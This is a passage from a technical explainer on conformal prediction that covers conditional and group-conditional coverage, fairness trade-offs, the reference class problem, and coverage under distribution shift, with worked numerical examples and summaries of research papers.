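The theorem depends on allowing every possible subgroup, and useful guarantees do exist for groups that the user names in advance.

### What escapes the theorem

The impossibility proof applies only to input values that have probability zero. If the inputs have only a few possible values, the user can calibrate separately for each value, and coverage then holds at every one. However, each value requires at least 19 calibration cases of its own to give a finite interval at 95% coverage. Ten yes-or-no symptoms have 1,024 combinations, which require at least 19,456 calibration cases, and twenty symptoms require almost 20 million.

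Many datasets fall between these extremes, with some inputs that repeat and many that don't. Barber's *Distribution-free inference* considers such data for a related problem, finding intervals for the average answer at each input. The intervals can shrink towards zero width only if the number of input values that account for most of the probability is much smaller than n², so that some values appear at least twice among n cases. If there are far more values than that, repeats are so rare that the inputs are effectively continuous.

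Another approach is to assume that the distribution of answers changes gradually with the input. This excludes the altered distribution in the proof, where the answer jumps at a single point, and lets the doctor learn about a new patient from patients with similar records. Lei and Wasserman, among others, developed methods that use the cases in a neighbourhood of x and shrink the neighbourhood as data accumulate. Their conditional coverage approaches the target as n grows, but it is not guaranteed at any particular n. The right size of neighbourhood also depends on how smooth the relationship is, and Barber notes that a method cannot adapt to that smoothness automatically.

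Stronger assumptions can give exact conditional coverage with finite data. In linear regression with normally distributed errors of constant spread, the textbook prediction interval has exactly the stated coverage at every input. Its width varies with the input, and coverage stays the same because the prediction error divided by its estimated standard deviation follows the same t distribution at every input. This holds whenever there are more cases than coefficients, but it fails if the relationship is not linear or the errors are not normal.

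A user can make such assumptions without giving up the marginal guarantee. Barber describes a method that estimates the whole distribution of answers for each input, then scores an answer by how far its estimated percentile is from the 50th. Marginal coverage holds however bad the estimate is, and conditional coverage holds in the limit if the estimate converges to the true distribution. This is probably the best compromise for most users, provided they do not present conditional coverage as guaranteed.

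### Limits on how uneven coverage can be

Marginal coverage alone limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. If more than a fraction δ had error rates above α/δ, the average error rate would exceed α. With α = 0.05, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of at least 75%, and at least 90% have coverage of at least 50%. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the bound falls to zero at δ = α, so 5% of inputs could still have no coverage.

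Colombo also derives a bound that uses V, the variance of coverage across inputs. At least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least

1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ).

With α = 0.05 and V = 0.01, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 65%. For the same α, Colombo estimated V at between 0.007 and 0.015 for several conformal methods on four datasets. These estimates are rough because they rely on the coverage of a handful of nearest neighbours for each input. With five neighbours, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.0095 even if coverage were exactly 95% everywhere. Turning an estimate into a guarantee also requires a known limit on its error at every input, and nobody can establish that limit for continuous inputs without assumptions such as smoothness.

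In *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, Lee and Ren (2025) propose a target that penalises large error rates. If α(x) is the error rate at input x, the target requires the average of α(X)ᵏ to be at most αᵏ. With k = 1 this is marginal coverage, and as k grows it approaches conditional coverage. In the weather example, the interval of ±2.37 degrees has error rates of about 2% on settled days and 43% on stormy days. Averaged over all days, the square of the error rate is 0.037, well above the 0.01 that k = 2 allows at α = 0.1. Widening every interval to ±3.65 degrees would meet the target and raise coverage on stormy days from 57% to 78%.

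This target is hard to reach for k = 2 or more when inputs are continuous. Estimating the square of an error rate requires two answers for the same input, to see how often the set misses both, but continuous inputs do not repeat. Lee and Ren therefore average the error rate over a neighbourhood of inputs. They draw neighbourhoods at random, take pairs of cases within each, and raise the threshold until the set rarely misses both cases in a pair.

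The guarantee is distribution-free and holds at any n. At α = 0.1 and k = 2, a randomly drawn neighbourhood has an error rate of 20% or more with probability at most (0.1/0.2)², or a quarter. Marginal coverage alone would give a bound of a half. However, the error rate can still be high in a region much smaller than a neighbourhood. The method also uses one threshold for all inputs, so reducing the error rate on hard cases enlarges the sets for easy ones too.

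### How fast the coverage error can shrink

More data make it possible to control coverage within a richer collection of groups. In *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024) find the fastest rate at which the coverage error can shrink as the data grow. They define this error as how far coverage departs from its target across the collection, given the calibration set. If they averaged over calibration sets instead, a useless procedure that returns everything or nothing at random could score perfectly. They measure the richness of the collection by its *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that the groups can divide up in every possible way.

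For the hardest distributions, no method that sets a threshold for each input can have an expected coverage error smaller than a constant times

√(dα(1 − α)/n).

Suppose d inputs are equally common and the groups can divide them in every possible way. Getting coverage right at each input requires a separate threshold, and each threshold has only about n/d calibration cases. The formula is the sampling error for a single threshold, √(α(1 − α)/n), with n replaced by n/d. A collection with 100 times the VC dimension therefore needs 100 times as many calibration cases for the same accuracy. If the collection contains every possible group of continuous inputs, d is infinite and no amount of data is enough.

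Areces and colleagues show that the estimator underlying a 2023 algorithm by Gibbs and colleagues already achieves this dependence on d and n, apart from terms that matter less as n grows. Allowing prediction sets to have a lower as well as an upper limit on the score improves only the constant. Getting substantially more even coverage from the same data therefore requires a simpler collection of groups or stronger assumptions.

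## What can be guaranteed for groups of cases?

Although no method can usefully guarantee coverage at every individual input, a user can name a list of groups in advance and guarantee coverage within each of them. This is *group-conditional coverage*. For a group G of inputs, it requires

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α.

The groups might be age bands at a clinic, kinds of weather, or language model prompt topics. If every case belongs to exactly one group, the user can calibrate each group separately.

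### Separate calibration

Vovk and colleagues introduced separate calibration in 2003 as *Mondrian conformal prediction*. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) explains that the name refers to Piet Mondrian's paintings of non-overlapping rectangles. The user sorts the calibration cases into groups, uses the split procedure to find a threshold for each group, and applies that group's threshold to new cases in it. The rank proof still holds within each group because the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable there.

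The forecaster's errors are three times as spread out on stormy days as on settled ones. With enough data, calibrating separately for each kind of day gives each its own interval width and 90% coverage.

The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration cases. At a 95% target, a group needs at least 19 cases to get a finite threshold, so a group with ten gets a prediction set that contains every possible answer. Ten cases give a finite threshold only for targets up to 10/11, or about 91%. Even at 90%, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and true coverage in the group falls below 80% for 11% of calibration sets. A user with 1,000 calibration cases can have at most 52 groups with finite thresholds at 95%, and only if the cases are spread almost evenly among them.

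### Calibration by true label

The groups can also depend on the true answer. *Label-conditional coverage* requires the target rate among the cases with each label:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every label y.

The true label of a new case is unknown, so the user compares each candidate label's score with that label's own threshold. For example, a clinic includes "disease" in a patient's prediction set if the score for "disease" is no higher than the threshold calculated from past patients who had the disease.

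This matters most for rare labels. If 1% of patients have the disease and α = 0.05, the sets could leave out "disease" for every ill patient and still have 99% marginal coverage. Label-conditional calibration rules this out, but 1,000 calibration patients include only about ten ill ones. That is too few for a finite threshold at 95%, so every patient's set includes "disease", and the guarantee holds without helping the doctor decide who is ill.

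Label-conditional coverage is also easy to misread. For "disease", it is the share of ill patients whose sets include that label, but a doctor who sees a set containing only "disease" wants to know how likely that patient is to be ill. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, every set contains exactly one label, and coverage is 95% for both labels. The set is then "disease" for 95 ill patients and 495 healthy ones, so about 84% of the patients with that set are healthy.

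### Overlapping groups

Many groups of interest overlap, such as women, smokers and patients under 25. A clinic could calibrate every combination separately, but each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations. Barber and colleagues proposed calculating a threshold for every group that contains the new patient and using the largest, so that each group gets at least the threshold it needs. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès note in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (2023) that this can produce very wide intervals, with coverage far above the target, and can be infeasible to compute.

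Their own method starts from another way of writing conditional coverage. Coverage equals 1 − α at every input (apart from a set of inputs with probability zero) exactly when

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 if it does not. To see why, suppose coverage is too high at some inputs and too low at others. Let f be +1 at the former and −1 at the latter. Every deviation then adds a positive amount, so the average cannot be zero.

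No method can guarantee this for every f without assumptions, but a user can require it for a smaller class of functions. If f can only be a constant, the condition is marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the condition is coverage within that group. For a list of groups, the class consists of all weighted sums of the groups' 0/1 functions.

The thresholds that achieve this come from *quantile regression*, which estimates a quantile as a function of the input. The threshold for a case is now a sum of adjustments, one for each group the case belongs to. If "everyone" is one of the groups, its adjustment serves as a starting value. The regression chooses the adjustments that minimise the total *pinball loss*, which for a score S and threshold t is

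(1 − α)(S − t) if S ≥ t, and α(t − S) if S < t.

With α = 0.1, raising a threshold slightly lowers the loss by 0.9 times the increase for each score above it and raises the loss by 0.1 times the increase for each score below it. When the loss is at its minimum, about one score in ten is above its threshold. This must be true within every listed group, because otherwise changing that group's adjustment would reduce the loss.

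Fitting the regression to the calibration cases alone would make the thresholds slightly too low, for the same reason that training errors are too small. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include the new case, as in full conformal prediction. They refit the thresholds with each candidate answer in turn and keep the candidate if its score is no higher than the new threshold. When the candidate is the true answer, all n + 1 cases enter the regression in the same way, so the balance within each group also holds on average for the new case. They prove that a candidate with a higher score is never easier to include than one with a lower score, so a computer can search for the cutoff instead of trying every value.

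Coverage in each group is then at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution. If the scores have a continuous distribution given the input, coverage is also at most

1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × P(X ∈ G)).

With five groups and 999 calibration cases, coverage in a group with a tenth of the population can exceed the target by at most 5 percentage points. For a group with a hundredth of the population, the limit is 50 points, which is too loose to be useful. A randomised version of the method gives coverage of exactly 1 − α in every group.

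The method doesn't help the group with ten calibration cases. With the new case, the group has eleven scores, and at most 5% of them may lie above their thresholds. Since 5% of eleven is less than one, no score may lie above its threshold, so the set again contains every answer.

### An example with two groups

Suppose a forecaster wants 90% coverage over all days, and also over stormy days and winter days separately. Each combination of season and weather makes up a quarter of days. Absolute errors are spread evenly from zero to 2 degrees on settled summer days, 4 on stormy summer days, 4 on settled winter days and 8 on stormy winter days.

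With plenty of data, the regression gives a starting threshold of 1.6 degrees and adds 2.4 degrees each for a storm and for winter. The table compares this method with using a single threshold and with calibrating each of the four combinations separately.

| Kind of day | Single threshold | Storm and winter adjustments | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, summer | ±4.8, covers 100% | ±1.6, covers 80% | ±1.8, covers 90% |
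| Stormy, summer | ±4.8, covers 100% | ±4.0, covers 100% | ±3.6, covers 90% |
| Settled, winter | ±4.8, covers 100% | ±4.0, covers 100% | ±3.6, covers 90% |
| Stormy, winter | ±4.8, covers 60% | ±6.4, covers 80% | ±7.2, covers 90% |

The single threshold covers only 80% of stormy days and 80% of winter days. With the adjustments, both figures rise to 90%, and the average half-width falls from 4.8 to 4.0 degrees. But coverage on stormy winter days is still 80%, because the forecaster did not list that combination. Listing it would add a fourth number to the regression and give the same result as separate calibration.

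### Groups that depend on answers or thresholds

Bairaktari and colleagues extend the regression to overlapping groups defined by inputs and answers together. A moderator of online comments might want coverage both for toxic comments and for comments that mention a religion, and some comments are in both groups. The threshold depends on the candidate answer as well as the input. Calibrating separately by group or by label is a special case of this method.

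Group membership can also be partial. If a clinic does not record patients' ethnicity but can estimate it, each patient's estimated probability of belonging to a group can replace a yes-or-no label. The guarantee then applies to an average weighted by those probabilities, so its relevance to the real group depends on how accurate the estimates are. In tests on income prediction and toxic-comment detection, Bairaktari and colleagues report that their method came closest to the target coverage across groups.

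Within a group, coverage can also vary with the width of the interval, which the user can see. On winter days in the forecaster's example, intervals of ±4.0 degrees always contain the truth, while those of ±6.4 degrees contain it only 80% of the time. *Multivalid coverage* rules this out by requiring the target rate among the cases in a group that receive the same threshold. Jung, Noarov and colleagues gave a procedure for it in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2023). The procedure searches the calibration data for a group and threshold with the wrong coverage, moves the threshold for those cases, and repeats until no large gap remains between actual and target coverage. The guarantee is approximate, and each combination of group and threshold needs enough cases to estimate its coverage reliably.

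### The price of more groups

Barber and colleagues also studied infinite collections of groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a given patient. They adapted split conformal prediction to guarantee coverage for every sufficiently large group in the collection, and proved upper and lower bounds on how efficient intervals with this guarantee can be. Both bounds depend on the collection's VC dimension.

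For a finite list of d groups, Duchi analyses a cheaper form of the regression, which a user fits once to the calibration cases and then applies to every new case. With high probability over the calibration set, the error rate in every listed group exceeds α by no more than roughly

√(α × d × log n / n_G),

where n_G is the expected number of calibration cases in the group. This leaves out a constant and a smaller term. A group with a hundredth as many cases therefore has ten times the margin of error, and quadrupling the number of groups doubles it for all of them.

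In an earlier analysis by Jung and colleagues, the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, whereas Duchi's shrinks with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as much data with Duchi's analysis, compared with about sixteen times as much with the earlier one. The earlier analysis also required assumptions about the distribution of the scores, which Duchi's does not. Duchi's bound matches the lower limit of Areces and colleagues apart from a logarithmic factor, so for the hardest distributions no threshold method can do much better.

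These results describe how the error shrinks as data accumulate, and with small samples the cheaper regression often covers too rarely. In Duchi's simulations it fell clearly short when there were fewer than about ten calibration cases per adjustment. For normally distributed inputs, Duchi cites an approximation for its coverage:

(1 − α) − (d/n)(1/2 − α).

At α = 0.1 with ten cases per adjustment, coverage is 86%. Raising the target to 94.4% should bring it back to about 90%. This kind of correction worked well in the simulations, but there is no proof that it always does. The method of Gibbs and colleagues needs no correction, but it requires extra computation for every new case, and its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

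Longer lists also tend to make the prediction sets larger, even when the added groups turn out not to matter. Gibbs and colleagues simulated inputs that had no relation to the answer and required coverage across more and more of them. The intervals grew longer and the worst coverage error increased, although there was no real unevenness to correct.

### Measured failures

Uneven coverage is common on real data. *PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 17 regression datasets with a coverage target of 90%. Overall coverage was near or above the target on every dataset. The paper then split each dataset by its most important input and measured coverage within each part.

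Plain split conformal intervals, which have the same width for every case, covered 90.5% of house prices in Miami but fell short of the target for houses over 2,850 square feet. In California they also covered 90.5% overall but fell short in areas with a median income above $70,000. Dividing errors by an estimate of their size did not always help. Intervals built this way covered 90.1% of medical insurance charges overall but fell short for smokers, for whom the plain intervals reached the target. On power-plant output, every conformal method reached the target in every subgroup.

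Agarwal and colleagues were promoting their own method, which fits several models to resampled data and stretches each interval in proportion to its width. They observed that it maintained coverage across the subgroups they examined, with intervals over 20% shorter on average than the conformal ones. However, the method does not guarantee coverage within subgroups.

Gibbs and colleagues tested their method on data about US communities, predicting the rate of violent crime from population, income, unemployment, age and racial make-up. They used 650 communities for calibration and 694 for testing, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. Ordinary split conformal prediction had 90% coverage overall, but not when they weighted communities by the share of residents in each of four racial groups. Their method reached 90% under all four weightings. It also improved coverage for the communities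 with the highest share of each racial group, although they had not specified those communities as separate groups.

In that experiment, they asked for only approximate coverage across the other inputs. They could still use the fitted regression to estimate where coverage would miss the target. Estimated coverage was below the target in communities with older populations and above it in those with high incomes, and the estimates closely matched the coverage measured on test data.

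Sometimes a new case's group is unknown. Gibbs and colleagues studied a dataset of microscope images in which the task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received. Conditions varied between experiments, so they trained a model to guess which experiment an image came from and used its probabilities in place of group labels. Coverage was then close to the target across experiments and cell types, whereas split conformal prediction gave very uneven coverage.

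### Finding failures nobody listed

Checking coverage group by group can only find failures in the groups someone thought to check. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, instead train a classifier to predict from the input whether a test case is covered. If coverage is 1 − α at every input, no classifier can do better on average than predicting 1 − α every time. A classifier that does better on cases outside its training data therefore reveals uneven coverage. Its advantage over the constant prediction estimates a lower limit on the average gap between coverage and target.

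In one simulation, only one of eight inputs affected the size of the errors. Same-width intervals had uneven coverage, while the ideal intervals used for comparison had exactly 90% coverage everywhere. A common diagnostic, which clusters the inputs and averages the coverage gap over clusters, gave 1.6 percentage points for the uneven intervals and 1.4 for the ideal ones, too close to distinguish them. A search for the worst-covered slice of the input space found 74% coverage for the uneven intervals and 79% for the ideal ones, which wrongly suggests that the ideal intervals also failed. The classifier gave 9.1 points for the uneven intervals and −0.5 for the ideal ones. These figures come from 1,500 test cases.

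A value near zero is weaker evidence than a large one, because a better classifier might find a pattern that this one missed. On two of four real datasets, clustering found almost no gaps where modern classifiers found substantial ones. Braun and colleagues also found that, on real data, conformal methods with more even coverage often produced larger sets.

### Equal coverage and equal set size

Some users want prediction sets to be equally reliable and equally informative across groups, meaning that in each group the sets contain the truth equally often (equal coverage) and have the same average size (equal set size). Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that in general a method cannot achieve both.

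The conflict is easy to see when the score is the absolute error, because the threshold then determines the length of the interval. The forecaster, whose errors are larger on stormy days, needs intervals three times as long on those days to get equal coverage. If the intervals are ±2.37 degrees on all days, coverage is 98% on settled days and 57% on stormy ones. For classifiers, the relation between threshold and set size can differ between groups, so the proof needs further conditions. One sufficient condition is that the group that needs a higher threshold for equal coverage also has larger sets when both groups use the same threshold.

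Gao and colleagues also show that under a single threshold, groups' deviations from the target coverage cancel when weighted by group size. Settled days are 80% of all days and exceed the target by 8.2 points, while stormy days are 20% and fall short by 33 points. Multiplying each deviation by its group's share of days gives about 6.6 points in both cases. Coverage for a small group can therefore be far below the target while coverage for everyone else is only slightly above it.

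They measured the effects on three datasets with a 90% target. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) changes across groups. The last two columns give the change from a single threshold to equal coverage, and then from equal coverage to equal set size.

| Data and groups | Coverage gap, single threshold | Change in set size, equal coverage | Change in coverage, equal set size |
|---|---|---|---|
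| Professions from biographies: men, women | 0.15 points | 0.005 labels | 0.17 points |
| Relations between sentences: ten genres | 1.5 points | 0.053 labels | 2.1 points |
| Photographs of people: four age categories | 0.8 points | 0.17 labels | 2.0 points |

The conflict exists in all three, but for the biographies it is so small that a user could ignore it. It matters more when some groups are much harder to predict than others. Better data or a better model for the harder groups could narrow the gaps between groups in both coverage and set size, while recalibration only reduces one gap by widening the other.

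### Which groups should be on the list?

Every person belongs to many groups, and the user has to choose which ones to list. Philosophers of probability have long discussed a version of this problem. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. Both statistics can be true, but John Smith is English and has consumption, so the first is a reason for him to stay at home and the second is a reason to go.

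Hans Reichenbach discussed this as the problem of the *reference class* in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In conformal prediction, narrowing the class soon leaves too few calibration cases. Each detail the doctor adds about Smith makes the class more relevant to him but leaves fewer past patients in it. With fewer than 19, the doctor cannot give a finite 95% interval.

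Group-conditional methods remove part of the conflict by adjusting the prediction sets until every listed group has the same coverage. If Smith's doctor lists English patients and patients with consumption, the intervals can have 90% coverage in both groups. But coverage may still be lower among English patients with consumption, as it was on stormy winter days, when it was 80%. In the worst case, a listed group with 90% coverage can contain a subgroup a tenth of its size in which every prediction set is wrong.

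Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this difficulty affects every major interpretation of probability, including those based on degrees of belief. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as fundamental, so that a probability always depends on stated circumstances. A doctor following this advice would tell a 22-year-old woman that the clinic's intervals are right for at least 90% of women and at least 90% of patients under 25. The doctor could not promise 90% for women under 25 unless the clinic had listed that group too.

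## What happens when new data differ from the calibration data?

The coverage guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. This assumption fails under *distribution shift*, when new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. For example, a forecaster may calibrate a model in summer and use it in winter, or a hospital may adopt a model that another hospital calibrated on its own patients.

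### Where the rank proof fails

Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, but a shift makes some ranks more likely than others. Suppose a forecaster's nine past absolute errors were uniformly distributed between 0 and 4 degrees, but the weather has changed and tomorrow's error is uniformly distributed between 0 and 8. Half the time, the new error is above 4 and ranks last. The other half of the time, it has the same distribution as the past errors, so each of the ten ranks has probability 1/10. Overall, ranks 1 to 9 have probability 5% each, and rank 10 has probability 55%. At α = 0.2, the prediction set contains the true answer when the rank is 8 or lower, so coverage is 8 × 5% = 40% instead of 80%.

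More calibration data from the old distribution would not help, because half of the new errors would still be larger than all the old ones. A shift can also raise coverage. If tomorrow's error were spread between 0 and 2 degrees, coverage would be 99.8%, and the intervals would be wider than necessary.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification*, call it hopeless to make meaningful statements about the new distribution without information on the type of shift, and they describe two common assumptions. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of labels for any given input stays the same. For example, a clinic might start to see older patients while the risk at each age stays the same. Under *label shift*, some labels become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. An epidemic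 can have this effect if it makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms.

### Reweighting for a change in inputs

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore marginal coverage under covariate shift by giving the calibration cases unequal weights. The weight w(x) of an input x is its probability density in the new population divided by its density in the old one. For a new input x, calibration case i gets the share

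p_i = w(X_i)/(w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)).

The threshold is the smallest score t such that the calibration cases with scores of at most t have at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary threshold.

The density ratio comes from the argument about slips of paper in a bag, where exchangeability made each of the n + 1 cases equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that all the cases arose with case i as the new one is the product of their old densities, multiplied by w(X_i). The product of old densities is the same for every i, so it cancels, and case i is the new one with probability p_i. The answers do not affect the weights because their distribution given the input is the same in both populations. If that distribution changed too,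 the weights would also depend on the answers, and the user has not seen the new answers.

Suppose 80% of days were settled and 20% stormy when the forecaster collected the errors, and now half of days are stormy. Settled days get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and stormy days 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Of the forecaster's original nine errors, those of 2.3 and 4.2 degrees came from stormy days. If the new day is settled, the weights add up to 10. The eight cases with errors of at most 3.0 degrees carry 69% of the total weight, and including the 4.2-degree error raises this to 94%. At α = 0.2, weighting therefore raises the threshold from 3.0 to 4.2 degrees. If the new day is stormy, it carries 21% of the total weight itself. The nine calibration cases then carry only 79%, just short of the required 80%, so the threshold is infinite because two stormy days are too few to calibrate for a season in which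 half the days are stormy.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. They created a shift by resampling the test cases so that some inputs became more common. The table gives average coverage over 5,000 random splits, with a 90% target.

| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary split conformal | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary split conformal | 82.2% |
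| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Weighting restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from split to split because a few heavily weighted cases strongly affected the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration cases is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. By this rule, the forecaster's nine days count as fewer than six. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with the effective number of calibration cases, its coverage varied almost exactly as much as the weighted method's.

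### Estimated and unbounded weights

Users rarely know the density ratio, but they can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which doesn't require the answers for the new inputs. If the classifier assigns probability p to an input being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant factor that cancels when the weights are converted to shares. In the aerofoil experiment, weights estimated by logistic regression and by random forests both gave 91.0% coverage. This was a favourable test, since each input had only five variables and the true ratio had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

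The guarantee is no longer exact when the weights are estimated. Lihua Lei and Candès proved that the loss of coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the weights over the old population. If the forecaster ignored the change in weather and gave every day a weight of 1, the error would be 0.375 on settled days and 1.5 on stormy ones. The bound would then be (0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1.5)/2, or 30 percentage points. The user cannot calculate this bound without knowing the true weights.

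Reweighting is also difficult when some inputs are much more common in the new population than in the old one. The random forests sometimes estimated a probability of 1 that an input came from the new population, which made its weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues restricted the estimated probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. If the new population contains inputs that could not occur in the old one, the true ratio is infinite for those inputs, and reweighting old cases cannot provide evidence about them.

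Even a finite ratio can make the calibration set effectively much smaller. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old population and about 1% of the new one, so its members have a weight of about 21. In earlier bounds on coverage for a given calibration set, the effective number of cases was the actual number divided by 21. Pournaderi shows that the reduction depends mainly on the average weight among the most heavily weighted fraction α of the new population. At α = 0.05 this average is 5.2, because the subgroup is only about a fifth of that fraction. The effective calibration set is therefore about a fifth of its nominal size.

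Capping the weights reduces this problem but introduces a bias. In the same example, capping every weight at 1 reduces the weights of 0.05% of the old population by about 20 each, which lowers coverage by at most one percentage point. The user can choose the cap before seeing any answers and raise the target coverage to make up for the bias.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that reweighting also requires the new distribution to be fixed independently of the calibration data. Reweighting therefore does not cover shifts caused by someone's response to the predictor.

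### A bound for any kind of shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do not assume a particular kind of shift. Instead, they bound how much coverage it can cost. The user gives each calibration case a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases that are probably similar to the new one, such as recent ones. The new case has weight 1, and the threshold is computed from the shares as before. Coverage is then at least

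1 − α − (w_1 d_1 + … + w_n d_n)/(1 + w_1 + … + w_n).

Here d_i is the *total-variation distance* between the joint distributions of the scores before and after swapping the new score with the i-th calibration score. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For exchangeable data every d_i is zero, so fixed weights do not reduce coverage.

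With equal weights, the proof differs only slightly from the rank argument. A score is "strange" if it is among the highest of the n + 1 scores, with the cutoff set so that at most α(n + 1) are strange. The prediction set misses the true answer exactly when the new score is strange.

1. Swap the new score with the i-th. Position i now holds the new score, so the probability that position i is strange equals the probability of a miss.
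2. By the definition of d_i, this is at most d_i more than the probability that position i was strange before the swap.
3. Average over all n + 1 positions. On average, at most a fraction α of them were strange before the swap, so the probability of a miss is at most α + (d_1 + … + d_n)/(n + 1).

In the example where the errors doubled, someone could detect a swap only if the new error was above 4 degrees, which happens half the time. Each d_i is therefore 1/2, so coverage falls by at most 9/10 × 1/2, or 45 percentage points. The bound guarantees at least 35% coverage, and actual coverage was 40%.

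This calculation was possible only because the example specified both distributions. A real forecaster has a long record of past errors but no sample of tomorrow's, and can use past data to estimate how far tomorrow's distribution has moved only by assuming that it changes in the same way as before. The distances are therefore usually unknown, and the bound is more useful for choosing weights than for stating a coverage rate.

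For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a factor of ρ with each step into the past. If the cases are independent and the distribution moves by at most ε in total-variation distance per step, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this is two percentage points. If the distribution instead changed abruptly k steps ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρ^k. With the same ρ, this is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300.

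With a smaller ρ, the method adapts faster but uses less data. At ρ = 0.9, the calibration weights add up to at most 9, so the new case has at least a tenth of the total weight, and the interval is infinite for any coverage target above 90%.

An additive loss matters most when the permitted error rate is small, since two extra percentage points triple an error rate of 1%. Barber and colleagues prove a better bound for a milder kind of shift. Suppose the cases are independent, and each calibration case comes from the new case's distribution with probability 1 − ε and from any other distribution with probability ε. If the permitted error rate is α, the actual error rate is at most α/(1 − ε). With α = 1% and ε = 10%, this limit is about 1.11%.

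### The electricity experiment

Barber and colleagues tested their method on records of electricity use in New South Wales and Victoria from 1996 to 1999. Using 3,444 morning measurements, they predicted how much electricity passed between the two states based on the price and demand in each. At each time point, they used the earlier data to form a 90% interval for the next measurement.

The experiment compared ordinary full conformal prediction, a version that used weights with ρ = 0.99, and a third version that also gave recent cases more weight when fitting the regression. Fitting a model this way breaks the symmetry that full conformal prediction needs, so the third version swaps the new case with a randomly chosen one before fitting, which preserves the bound. A repeat of the experiment used the same data in random order, which makes the cases exchangeable.

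| Method | Coverage, real order | Width, real order | Coverage, shuffled | Width, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% | 0.639 |
| Recent cases weighted in calibration | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% | 0.652 |
| Recent cases weighted in calibration and model fitting | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% | 0.663 |

The ordinary method lost most of its coverage in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier than before. Weighting restored nearly all of the lost coverage, and weighting the regression as well made the intervals narrower than the ordinary method's. On the shuffled data, the weights made the intervals only slightly wider.

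The method was less successful on the 2020 US presidential election. Barber and colleagues calibrated on counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in Democratic votes in the other counties, as a newsroom might on election night. They gave more weight to counties whose population in 2016 was similar to that of the county being predicted. With linear regression, coverage rose from 74.3% to 82.0%, and to 84.0% when they also weighted the regression, still well below the 90% target.

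### Adjusting the error rate as answers arrive

If the true answer arrives soon after each prediction, the user can correct for a shift without modelling it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working value α(t) that changes after every prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)).

Here error(t) is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working value by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.001, so the changes cancel if one prediction in ten is a miss.

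The long-run error rate approaches α for every possible sequence of data, as the following argument shows.

1. When α(t) is below zero, the method returns every possible answer. It cannot miss, so the working value rises. When α(t) is above one, the method returns the empty set. It must miss, so the working value falls.
2. A single step is always smaller than γ, so α(t) never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ.
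3. Adding up the first T updates gives α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(Tα − number of errors).
4. Rearranging, the average error rate minus α equals (α(1) − α(T+1))/(γT). Since α(T+1) is between −γ and 1 + γ, the size of this difference is at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(γT).

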